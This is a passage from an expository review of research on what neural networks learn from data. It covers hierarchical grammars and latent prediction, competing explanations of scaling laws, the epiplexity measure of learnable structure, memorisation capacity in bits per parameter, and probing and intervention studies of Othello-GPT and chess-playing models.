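How much structure a model learns from a dataset also depends on what it has to predict. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) studied networks that predict their own latents, the internal representations they have already formed of other parts of the input.

Predicting tokens gets harder at higher levels of the grammar because high-level symbols are many random expansions away from any visible token. Each expansion weakens the correlation and multiplies the data needed by m, the number of synonyms per symbol. A network that has rebuilt the first hidden level can partly avoid this by relating tokens to hidden symbols instead of to other tokens. Even so, learning the hidden levels below the top from tokens takes about v m^(L+1) examples, where v is the vocabulary size and L is the number of levels.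 If the network instead predicts hidden symbols from neighbouring hidden symbols, the distance is the same at every level, and about v m³ examples are enough at any depth. For 16 symbols, eight synonyms and four levels, the two formulas give about 524,000 and 8,200 examples.

Korchinski and colleagues proved the second result, up to logarithmic factors and under some conditions on the grammar, for an algorithm that repeatedly groups symbols by what occurs near them. They then tested data2vec, an existing method that trains one network to predict the internal activity of a slowly updated copy of itself. The network receives a partly masked input, while the copy receives the whole input. The data this method needed grew as a power of m, with an exponent of 2.8 and an error of 0.3 to 0.4, which is consistent with 3. Transformers of the same size trained to fill in masked tokens followed the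 formula that requires more data.

The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models need more than 100,000 times as much language as a child does. They have shown the reduction in data only on artificial grammars, and propose testing it on real text next. Even so, the result means that a dataset can contain enough evidence to reveal a hidden structure, even though a model that predicts tokens, however good, would need far more data to find it.

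### Other explanations of scaling laws

Scaling laws have several possible explanations besides hierarchical structure, so a good power-law fit is not enough to conclude that a model has found such structure.

An older explanation starts from the dimension of the data. Photographs contain many thousands of numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of those ways, d, is the dimension of the "data manifold". If a model predicts by interpolating between nearby examples, its error depends on the distance to them, which shrinks as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of training examples. This gives a power law, and fits the idea that models generalise because new examples resemble ones they were trained on. But with d = 50, a published estimate for ImageNet, halving the distance would take about 10¹⁵ times as many pictures. Cagnetta and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that the theory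 can work at such dimensions only if the right answer changes more smoothly between examples than is realistic. Their networks also learned tasks that had neither a low dimension nor smooth answers.

Another theory, which Cagnetta and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Michaud and others, divides the model's task into many separate skills, or "quanta". Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, the amount of data P needed to learn the n-th is proportional to n^(1+a), so the loss falls as P^(−a/(1+a)). The skills could be deep or shallow rules, so the theory is compatible with both the local-rules answer and the recovery answer.

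A model's loss can also follow a power law when the data contain none. For *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers on random walks over a network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links. Each point in a walk depends only on the one before it, so the model only has to learn the probabilities of moving from one point to another. Neither the links nor the walks follow a power law, but with more data, the loss fell as a power law, and an exponential curve fitted much worse.

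Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and not from the data. As the predictions become more certain, softmax passes on ever smaller corrections, which slows training so that the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3. The data would then affect only the constant in front of the power law. Published fits for the Chinchilla language models gave exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, both close to 1/3. Liu and Gore present their claim as a hypothesis that needs more work. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) locates the key effect in attention, the part of a transformer that weights earlier tokens.

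On new datasets, the exponent should change with γ and β if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, and stay near 1/3 if Liu and Gore are. The present evidence doesn't show which account is right. The predicted exponents for TinyStories and WikiText differ by only 0.044, about one and a half times their combined standard error, so these two datasets are a weak test of whether the exponent depends on the text. The measured values also depend on the fitting method. Barkeshli and colleagues found a data exponent of about 0.5 for small transformers on ordinary text and on several simplified versions of it. They warn that ignoring the floor below which the loss cannot fall can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half. Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract such a floor from the curves they rescaled, which may account for part of the gap between 0.5 and their lower values.

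Even if researchers agreed on the exponent's value, they could not identify the mechanism from it, because different theories can predict the same value. The theory of separate skills, for example, also gives 1/3 if a is 0.5. The scaling law for Waymo's driving forecasts is therefore compatible with any of these accounts.

### Learning grammar from distributions

Following what a model learns during training gives more direct evidence. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (2026), Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott did this for an artificial language in which every sentence contains one word from each of four categories, in a fixed order. Some categories divide into subcategories, which divide into smaller groups. Words in each of these smaller groups can be followed only by words from particular groups, much as different English verbs fit different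 kinds of sentence.

A hundred small transformers learned the broad word categories first, then the subcategories, and finally the smallest groups. Early in training, they gave high probabilities to words that belonged to the right broad category but never appeared in that context in the training data. These probabilities were sometimes higher than those of words that did appear there. A table of observed word sequences would not make this mistake, so the models had formed a general category and later learned its exceptions.

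This order looks like the reverse of that in the random hierarchy model, where the lowest hidden level is learned first. But the levels there are parts of a larger whole, whereas the broad categories here contain narrower ones. In both cases, the trained model may learn the pattern with the strongest statistical signal first. Wang and colleagues draw conclusions about large language models from their result, which is a large extrapolation from transformers that have one layer and represent each word with four numbers. A representation this small may itself favour broad categories.

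In a related experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn facts about a combination of words that are not true of the words separately (*Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*). They made an artificial language with two three-word patterns, BAA and ABA, where A and B are categories of twenty words each. Words from category M occur in sentences with BAA, and words from category N in sentences with ABA. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so counting which words occur together cannot separate M from N. The researchers also added sentences that removed any direct correlation between M and N.

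The main model separated A from B after 4,000 training steps, and M from N after 39,200. A model trained on a control language, in which both M and N went with ABA, never separated them in 1.5 million steps. Across 100 models in each of three sizes, the models also predicted the right category for word combinations that were not in the training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that once a model detects a pattern, it starts to treat the pattern as a unit and learn the contexts in which it appears.

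This resembles the step in the random hierarchy model where a network replaces a pair with a hidden symbol and looks for correlations at the next level. But the evidence covers only one such step, and the patterns are visible in the text. Once the model has the word categories, it would be enough to learn two local rules, that BAA goes with M and that ABA goes with N.

### Where the theory stops

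The grammars in these theories are much more regular than real language. In the random hierarchy model, every tree has the same shape, a symbol's expansions are all equally likely, and each string has only one possible analysis. English sentences vary in shape, and some are ambiguous, such as "I saw the man with the telescope", which has two analyses. The model's rules also ignore context, and rules of that kind can describe most English syntax but not all of it. There is also no full proof that ordinary training leads a deep network to infer hidden symbols from correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues proved a simplified case with one training step and one part of the input, and the other evidence is experimental.

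Even in a tidy grammar, different hidden structures can produce exactly the same data. Korchinski and colleagues point out that unlabelled strings cannot reveal the top level of their model. With 16 top symbols and eight expansions each, there are 128 valid expansions, all equally common. Any division of these into 16 groups of eight would produce the same strings with the same frequencies. A modest number of labelled examples, however, can show which division the program used.

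The same problem occurs in natural language in a less extreme form. To turn "the dog can bark" into a question, a learner could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give "can the dog bark?". They differ only on sentences such as "the dog that can bark will run", where moving the first auxiliary gives nonsense. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler alternative, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one. As with the stars and moons, which rule a network learns depends partly on its design.

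## Measurement: how much structure a model has taken from its data

A model's final loss measures how well it predicts, but not how much it had to learn. Two models can reach the same loss even though one has learned a few simple rules and the other has learned many. To compare them, researchers need to measure the structure each has taken from its data, separate from the randomness it could not predict. Neither of information theory's two standard measures of how much information an object contains does this.

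### Why entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are not enough

Shannon entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes of a random process, where p is the probability of each outcome. It is the smallest average number of bits needed to record the outcome. A million fair coin flips have an entropy of a million bits, and their Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs them) is almost certainly also close to a million bits. But a model trained on these flips learns nothing that helps it predict the next million flips. A high value on either measure can therefore come from noise alone.

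Both measures also ignore how much computation a learner would need to find the structure. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. If a 256-bit seed produces a billion bits, the output has an entropy of at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But a learner without the seed might have to try 2²⁵⁶ seeds to find this structure, so in practice it can't distinguish the billion bits from noise.

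AlphaZero shows the opposite problem. This DeepMind program learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, so a short program could reproduce the trained network, given enough time. The network's tens of millions of parameters therefore have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, which would imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

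A less well-known measure, sophistication, does separate structure from noise. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the object is typical. But this measure also allows unlimited computation, and mathematicians cannot prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a fixed limit, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

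### Two-part codes and epiplexity

A two-part code describes a model first, and then the data with the model's help. For a model H and data x, the total length in bits is

L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H))

where L(H) is the length of the model's description and P(x | H) is the probability the model gives to the data. Suppose that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone records a million flips. Writing them out directly takes a million bits. Stating that heads has a probability of 0.9 might take 50 bits, after which a good code needs about 469,000 bits for the flips. A model that lists every flip leaves nothing over for the second part, but is itself a million bits long. The shortest of these descriptions divides the data into 50 bits of structure and 469,000 bits of randomness.

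To account for the learner's limits, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, allow only models that run within a fixed number of steps, T. Let X be the whole dataset, treated as a random draw. Among the programs that can both generate such datasets and calculate their probabilities within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The epiplexity of the data is the length of this best program, and the time-bounded entropy is what remains:

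S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))]

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability describes them as well as possible. A string that repeats 01 has almost no epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the time bound T grows only polynomially with the string's length, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly constant epiplexity and time-bounded entropy close to its full length. To a learner with that much time but no seed, the output looks almost entirely random.

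Epiplexity depends on the amount of data as well as on T. In the driving example, a description of yielding would not count towards the epiplexity of a small set of recordings, even though the drivers did yield, because the description would take more bits than it saved.

### Estimating structure from the loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. They encode the training process rather than the parameters themselves, because even an untrained network has millions of parameters, and the space needed to store them would greatly overstate what the network has learned.

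In the simpler method, called prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, both sides train on that token, and they continue in the same way. The number of bits sent is the sum of the losses during training. At the end, the receiver has both the training data and the trained network. Encoding the same data with the finished network would have taken the final loss times the number of tokens, so the difference is an estimate of the network's own length:

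|P| ≈ Σ (loss at step i − final loss)

On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above its final value.

Consider a made-up dataset of a billion tokens, on which the loss after t tokens is 3 + 2·exp(−t/1,000,000) bits per token. The loss starts at 5 bits and is very close to 3 after ten million tokens. The area above 3 is

∫ 2·exp(−t/1,000,000) dt = 2 × 1,000,000 = 2 million bits

Encoding the dataset with the finished model takes 3 bits for each of the billion tokens, or 3 billion bits. The estimate is therefore 2 million bits of structure (250 kilobytes) and 3 billion bits of residual randomness. On another dataset, the loss might follow 3 + 2·exp(−t/100,000,000). This loss also ends at 3 bits, but the area between the curve and that final value is 100 times as large, so the model has taken in about 200 million bits of structure.

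A badly chosen learning rate can also make the loss fall more slowly, even when the data has no extra structure. The definition guards against this by requiring the shortest total description. Finzi and colleagues therefore tune the training settings and train models of many sizes. They count the computation for both training and encoding the data, and at each compute limit they keep the run with the shortest total description.

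They call the area estimate heuristic for two reasons. It subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference need not be an upper limit on anything. The argument also shows only that a program of about this length exists, not that it runs within the time allowed. They recommend the method for rough rankings of datasets, especially when a loss curve from an expensive training run is already available.

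Their stricter method, requential coding, does not use bits to encode the randomness in the training data. A teacher model trained on the real data generates artificial tokens, and a student model trains on those. The sender and receiver both have a copy of the student. Suppose the teacher gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 1/2, while the student gives them 1/4 and 3/4. Encoding the teacher's token with the student's predictions takes 1.21 bits on average, but one of those bits only records which token was drawn. Any other random draw from the teacher would work equally well for training, so a code that uses randomness shared by the sender and receiver needs only about 0.21 bits.

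This difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions. Adding it up over all training steps gives the length of the student:

|P| ≈ Σ KL(teacher at step i ‖ student at step i)

The small overhead of each step hardly matters when a step covers many long sequences. The receiver can rebuild the student by replaying its training, so this is a real code with a known running time.

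Finzi and colleagues compared the two estimates on cellular automata, two kinds of inference task, and natural data. The area estimate was usually several times larger than the stricter one, but the two correlated well, particularly within each group of datasets. The researchers warn that the estimates may not correlate well on other data. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long to run.

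### Same rules, different amounts of structure

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They used three rules and measured epiplexity for 100 million tokens of output.

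| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not improve | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, with partly predictable patterns | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's previous value, so after 48 steps the starting row has just moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can learn to recognise more and more of them. The programs that generate the three datasets differ only in an eight-bit table, so their lengths cannot explain these results.

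The order of the same data can change how much a model learns from it. Shannon entropy does not depend on order, because predicting x and then y involves the same total uncertainty as predicting y and then x. But one direction can be much harder for a learner with limited computation. For example, recovering two large primes from their product is much harder than multiplying them. Finzi and colleagues found a similar difference with eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton. Transformers predicted the final row from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible, but fell short of that limit when predicting the starting row from the final row.

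They then tested the effect of data order using games from Lichess, an online chess site. One version of the dataset listed each game's moves followed by the final board, and the other put the final board first. They trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on each version and measured epiplexity for 5 billion tokens. A model can work out the final board by simply applying the moves in order, but to predict the moves from the final board, it has to infer how the game got there.

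With enough computation, the board-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so it was harder to predict but models learned more from it. With little computation, the gap disappeared. Finzi and colleagues suggest that small models learn only surface statistics that both orders share, and that with more computation the harder task forces models to represent the board in more detail. The epiplexity estimate cannot confirm this because it counts bits without showing what they represent. Other researchers have looked directly for board representations inside game-playing networks.

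### Can a model learn more structure than its generating program contains?

No model can predict data better on average than the true probabilities of the process that generated them, but Finzi and colleagues argue that a simple process can still teach a model complex things. Generating data and predicting them are different tasks, and for a learner with limited computation, prediction can require a longer program than generation does.

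They illustrate this with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about detective novels. To predict the murderer's name, a reader must work it out from the clues. The author did not need that skill, because the author could choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

One experiment reproduces this situation with random sequences made from eight distinct symbols. A program generates each sequence of 512 symbols using a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The model receives the table with the entries for some symbols hidden, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it has to look up the visible probabilities and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The generating program never estimates probabilities, but the transformers' losses reached a level that requires both methods. Estimated epiplexity was higher when one to seven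 symbols were hidden than when none or all eight were, because a single method is enough in those two cases.

A harder version used four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row. With h cells hidden, the loss on the whole output row eventually fell to h bits, the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to reach this minimum grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were testing all 2^h possible starting rows. Estimated epiplexity also grew with h.

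The claim depends on limited computation because a predictor with unlimited computation can run the generating program on every possible hidden state, discard those that contradict the data, and add up the probabilities of the rest. This takes only a short loop around the generating program, so the predictor is barely longer than the program itself. With five hidden bits there are 32 cases to try, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. A learner that cannot try them all needs a faster method, which may take many more bits to describe.

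In another experiment, more computation made the learned program shorter. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row after 64 steps of rule 54. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out the row after every four steps. At lower compute budgets, the direct models gave the shortest total description, and their epiplexity rose with computation, probably because they learned more of the travelling patterns and their collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly gave the shortest description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. These models had probably learned the simple rule itself and were applying it repeatedly.

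The models that had probably recovered the hidden rule had lower epiplexity than those that relied on many learned patterns. High epiplexity therefore means that a model has learned a lot about its data, but not that it has found the process that generated them.

The theoretical support for the claim is still weak. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a billion bits, the base-2 logarithm is only about 30. They also suggest, but have not proved, that there is no limit to how much longer the best predictor can be than the generating program.

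The experiments also do not show that every program with the same compute budget needs the extra structure. The definition of epiplexity allows any program, and a short conventional one can simulate 64 steps on 64 cells with 4,096 table look-ups, far less work than a transformer does to predict one row. Trying 32 possible starting rows is also quick. Under the formal definition, the epiplexity of these artificial datasets should therefore be close to the length of their generating programs, even at the budgets in the experiments. The same applies to the apparent randomness of rule 30 after 48 steps.

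The experiments measure how much structure transformers acquire through ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues list using a single architecture among their sources of error, but expect such errors to be small in most cases. For these automata, the error is probably large. Finzi and colleagues also mention that the definition can be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach, and their results make more sense with that restriction. The objection is weaker for natural text, because nobody knows a short and fast program for it.

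### Text, images and transfer

Training on text helps models with tasks as distant as controlling robots, while training on images usually doesn't help as broadly. To see whether epiplexity could explain this, Finzi and colleagues estimated it for 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures. They used the teacher-student method, with models of up to 160 million parameters. Each token was one character or the brightness of one pixel. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then the pictures, even though the pictures contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

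For larger datasets, they derive the area estimate from published scaling laws. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D₀/D)^β, then with unlimited computation the epiplexity of a dataset of M tokens is about

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · M^(1−β)

The constants for text are β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion, with loss measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion text tokens and about 5 billion bits for a trillion pixel values from 32 × 32 pictures.

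The unit affects this comparison. Another set of constants applies to pictures that a separate network has first converted into a grid of codes, each representing a patch. A trillion of these codes contain about 14 billion bits by the same formula. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the codes let a model concentrate on higher-level content. But a code also covers more of a picture than a pixel value does, so part of the increase may come from the larger unit.

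The chess models provide a more direct test of transfer. After further training on 50,000 examples, the board-first and moves-first models did about equally well on chess puzzles. The board-first models were significantly more accurate on a second task, judging from a board which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues take this result as support for a link between epiplexity and out-of-distribution generalisation.

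Similarity between the training and test formats could be a simpler explanation for some or all of the difference. In the second task, the input was a board followed by the answer. The board-first models had already learned to read a board and predict what came after it, while the moves-first models had only learned to write a board at the end. The board-first models' advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which were in the form of moves.

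Finzi and colleagues also reanalysed an existing method for choosing training text, which favours the parts of a collection on which the loss is falling fastest. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this method gave higher epiplexity and better results on later tasks than ordinary sampling. The higher epiplexity is not surprising, because choosing text on which the loss falls fast comes close to maximising the area estimate directly. The better results on later tasks are more informative, although they come from comparing only two ways of choosing data.

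The researchers stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, because a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) proposes a narrower measure for financial markets. It counts only the improvement over a benchmark in predicting a chosen quantity, such as returns, minus the information needed to describe the model and its representation of the data. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether the measure identifies useful market data. It also treats epiplexity as a property of data in a particular representation, for a particular task and budget, which fits the results for chess and pictures.

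### Memorised bits per parameter

Epiplexity concerns structure that helps to encode new data. A model can also store details of individual training examples, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the amount in bits too. It separates the information a model stores about its particular training set, called unintended memorisation, from the information it stores about the process that produces such text, called generalisation.

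To do this, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the true process. For a text x, unintended memorisation is about

log₂(1/p_ref(x)) − log₂(1/max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)))

where p_ref and p_model are the probabilities the two models give to x. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the trained model needs 220, it has memorised nothing. This avoids a problem with judging memorisation by whether a model can reproduce a text. A model might give the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ because it saw that line in training, or because it can do arithmetic. If the reference model can also do the arithmetic, the answer adds little to the memorisation count.

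Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the training set grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. For one model with 6.86 million parameters, that capacity was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

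Morris and colleagues' main estimate of capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter. With parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, the average was 3.51, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Doubling the storage to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra space did not hold additional data. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the sequences. They note that an earlier estimate, using a different method, was about 2 bits per parameter.

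They then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. With small training sets, the models memorised a large share of the text. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its loss on new text rose, and once the text exceeded that capacity, the loss fell rapidly. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to use patterns that many of them share. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen, so these successes came from predictable text rather than memorisation.

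By these figures, a much larger model would have little room to store its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models whose capacity they measured, which had at most 20 million parameters. The estimate is also an average, and because the experiments excluded duplicates, they provide little evidence about passages that appear many times in a training set.

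The division between memorisation and generalisation also depends on the reference model. For text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a much larger collection that included the data of the model being measured. Anything the reference model had memorised from that data would reduce the measured memorisation. Surface regularities also count as generalisation if the reference model has learned them. The rule that stars appear at the top right or bottom left would count, because it holds across the whole training distribution.

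## Experiments with known rules: what networks learn from board games and arithmetic

Researchers study what a model has learned by training networks on data generated by rules they know exactly, such as those of board games or modular arithmetic, and comparing the network's internal activity with the true state underlying the data. Several of these networks clearly represent that state. Some compute their answers with a short general algorithm, while others seem to use hundreds of local rules.

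### Why known rules allow a stricter test

Nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article, so nobody can check exactly how much of it a language model represents. In chess, the list of moves determines where every piece stands, even though it doesn't show the board. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed using chess to test whether language models track a hidden state.

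In their notation, a move is a starting square followed by a destination. A researcher can enter only the starting square, say f1, and see which destinations the model assigns high probability. If they all lie on diagonals, the model is treating the piece on f1 as a bishop.

Known rules also let researchers work out the right answer for positions that no game has ever reached, remove a chosen part of the possible games from the training set, and calculate how well a simpler rule would do. Researchers can often generate as much data as they like, so a network's failure need not be due to a lack of examples.

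### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. For a board game, researchers record one layer's activations after each move and train the probe on them, using the true contents of a square as labels. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer that lets it decode more complicated encodings.

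A successful probe can be misleading. Garg (2026) lists known problems in *How High Is 0.6?*: a powerful probe may compute the quantity itself, and even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained network and compare the scores.

To test whether the model uses the information, which this control does not show, researchers keep the input fixed and change the activations until the probe reads a different state. They then let the network continue. If its output changes to fit the new state, the output depends on what the probe read. Accurate predictions alone would not establish this, since networks trained on street routes or orbits can predict well without an accurate internal model of the system.

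### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show which player holds a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on such lists to predict the next move. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token. The model was given no information about the grid layout of the squares or the colours of the discs. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

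| Network | Illegal top prediction | Linear probe error (best layer) | Nonlinear probe error (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

To check whether memorisation could explain the low error, they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training set, which is a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on test sequences it had never seen.

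The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were far more accurate on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so training had produced something that resembled a board.

Li and colleagues changed the activations in five layers until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

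They repeated this with boards that no legal game can produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards never occurred in the training games, so the network could not have learned their legal moves by storing positions. This is the best evidence in the study that the network works out legal moves from an internal board.

### A simpler code for the board

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to read whether each disc was black or white, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT records discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe cannot make that switch because it only computes a weighted sum. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right for 99.6% of squares in the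 best layer, compared with 61.8% for always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game.

The new code also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations in each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced that average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Some of a probe's accuracy can still come from simple features of the move list. Garg calculated that about 80% of squares can be predicted from who played on each square and when, ignoring all flips. A linear black-or-white probe scored 74.5%, which is below that baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. A linear mine-or-theirs probe scored 98.6%, which covers 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board therefore still holds under this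 stricter comparison, but only the 20 or so percentage points above the baseline could test it.

### Chess and changed rules

Random games cover the possibilities of Othello much more evenly than human games do, and the linear methods worked poorly on the network trained on championship games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there were too few championship games, and trained GPT models on 16 million human chess games as plain text, one character at a time.

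The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square from the activations. Judged against a board without that piece, only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves were legal, mostly because it moved the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal, but the edit also made the model's representation of other pieces less distinct.

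Human games depend on the players' skill as well as on the rules. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" vector to the model's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. One possible explanation is that after random moves, the model predicts the kind of moves that weak players make, even though it is able to play better.

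The Othello finding holds across several network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and a variant, such as one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Editing the network's representation of the board during the variant game worked nearly as well with a probe trained on standard Othello as with one trained on the variant, so the network used largely the same board representation for both games.

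In another mixture, both games had the same rules, but the second used scrambled names for the squares. The probes for the two games initially looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means that vectors point the same way, and about 0 means that they are unrelated). Applying a single rotation to all the vectors in a layer raised the similarity to 0.98, while the best rotation of random vectors gave only 0.68. The relations between squares were therefore almost the same in both representations, despite the scrambled names.

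### One rule or many local rules

These experiments show that the networks represent the board, but not how they compute it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the online forum LessWrong, Lin and colleagues argue that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule they found is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

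Lin and colleagues found similar rules for legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, counted separately for each square and direction. They found 610 neurons that responded almost exactly when one of a few such patterns was on the board. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other squares. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely playable early.

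Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, with at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board. These trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. For squares outside the centre, the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. This almost eliminated the move's probability in 7.7% of positions where that pattern was present, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons affect the predictions in the way the trees describe, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways to find it.

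Othello-GPT also seems to use shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board was fully correct. At that stage of the game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are playable, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcuts.

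The two readings of Othello-GPT are compatible, because a network can represent the board accurately and still compute it with local rules. In their later paper on what counts as a world model, Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its internal board. The network has recovered the hidden state, but it may not have recovered the general rule for updating it.

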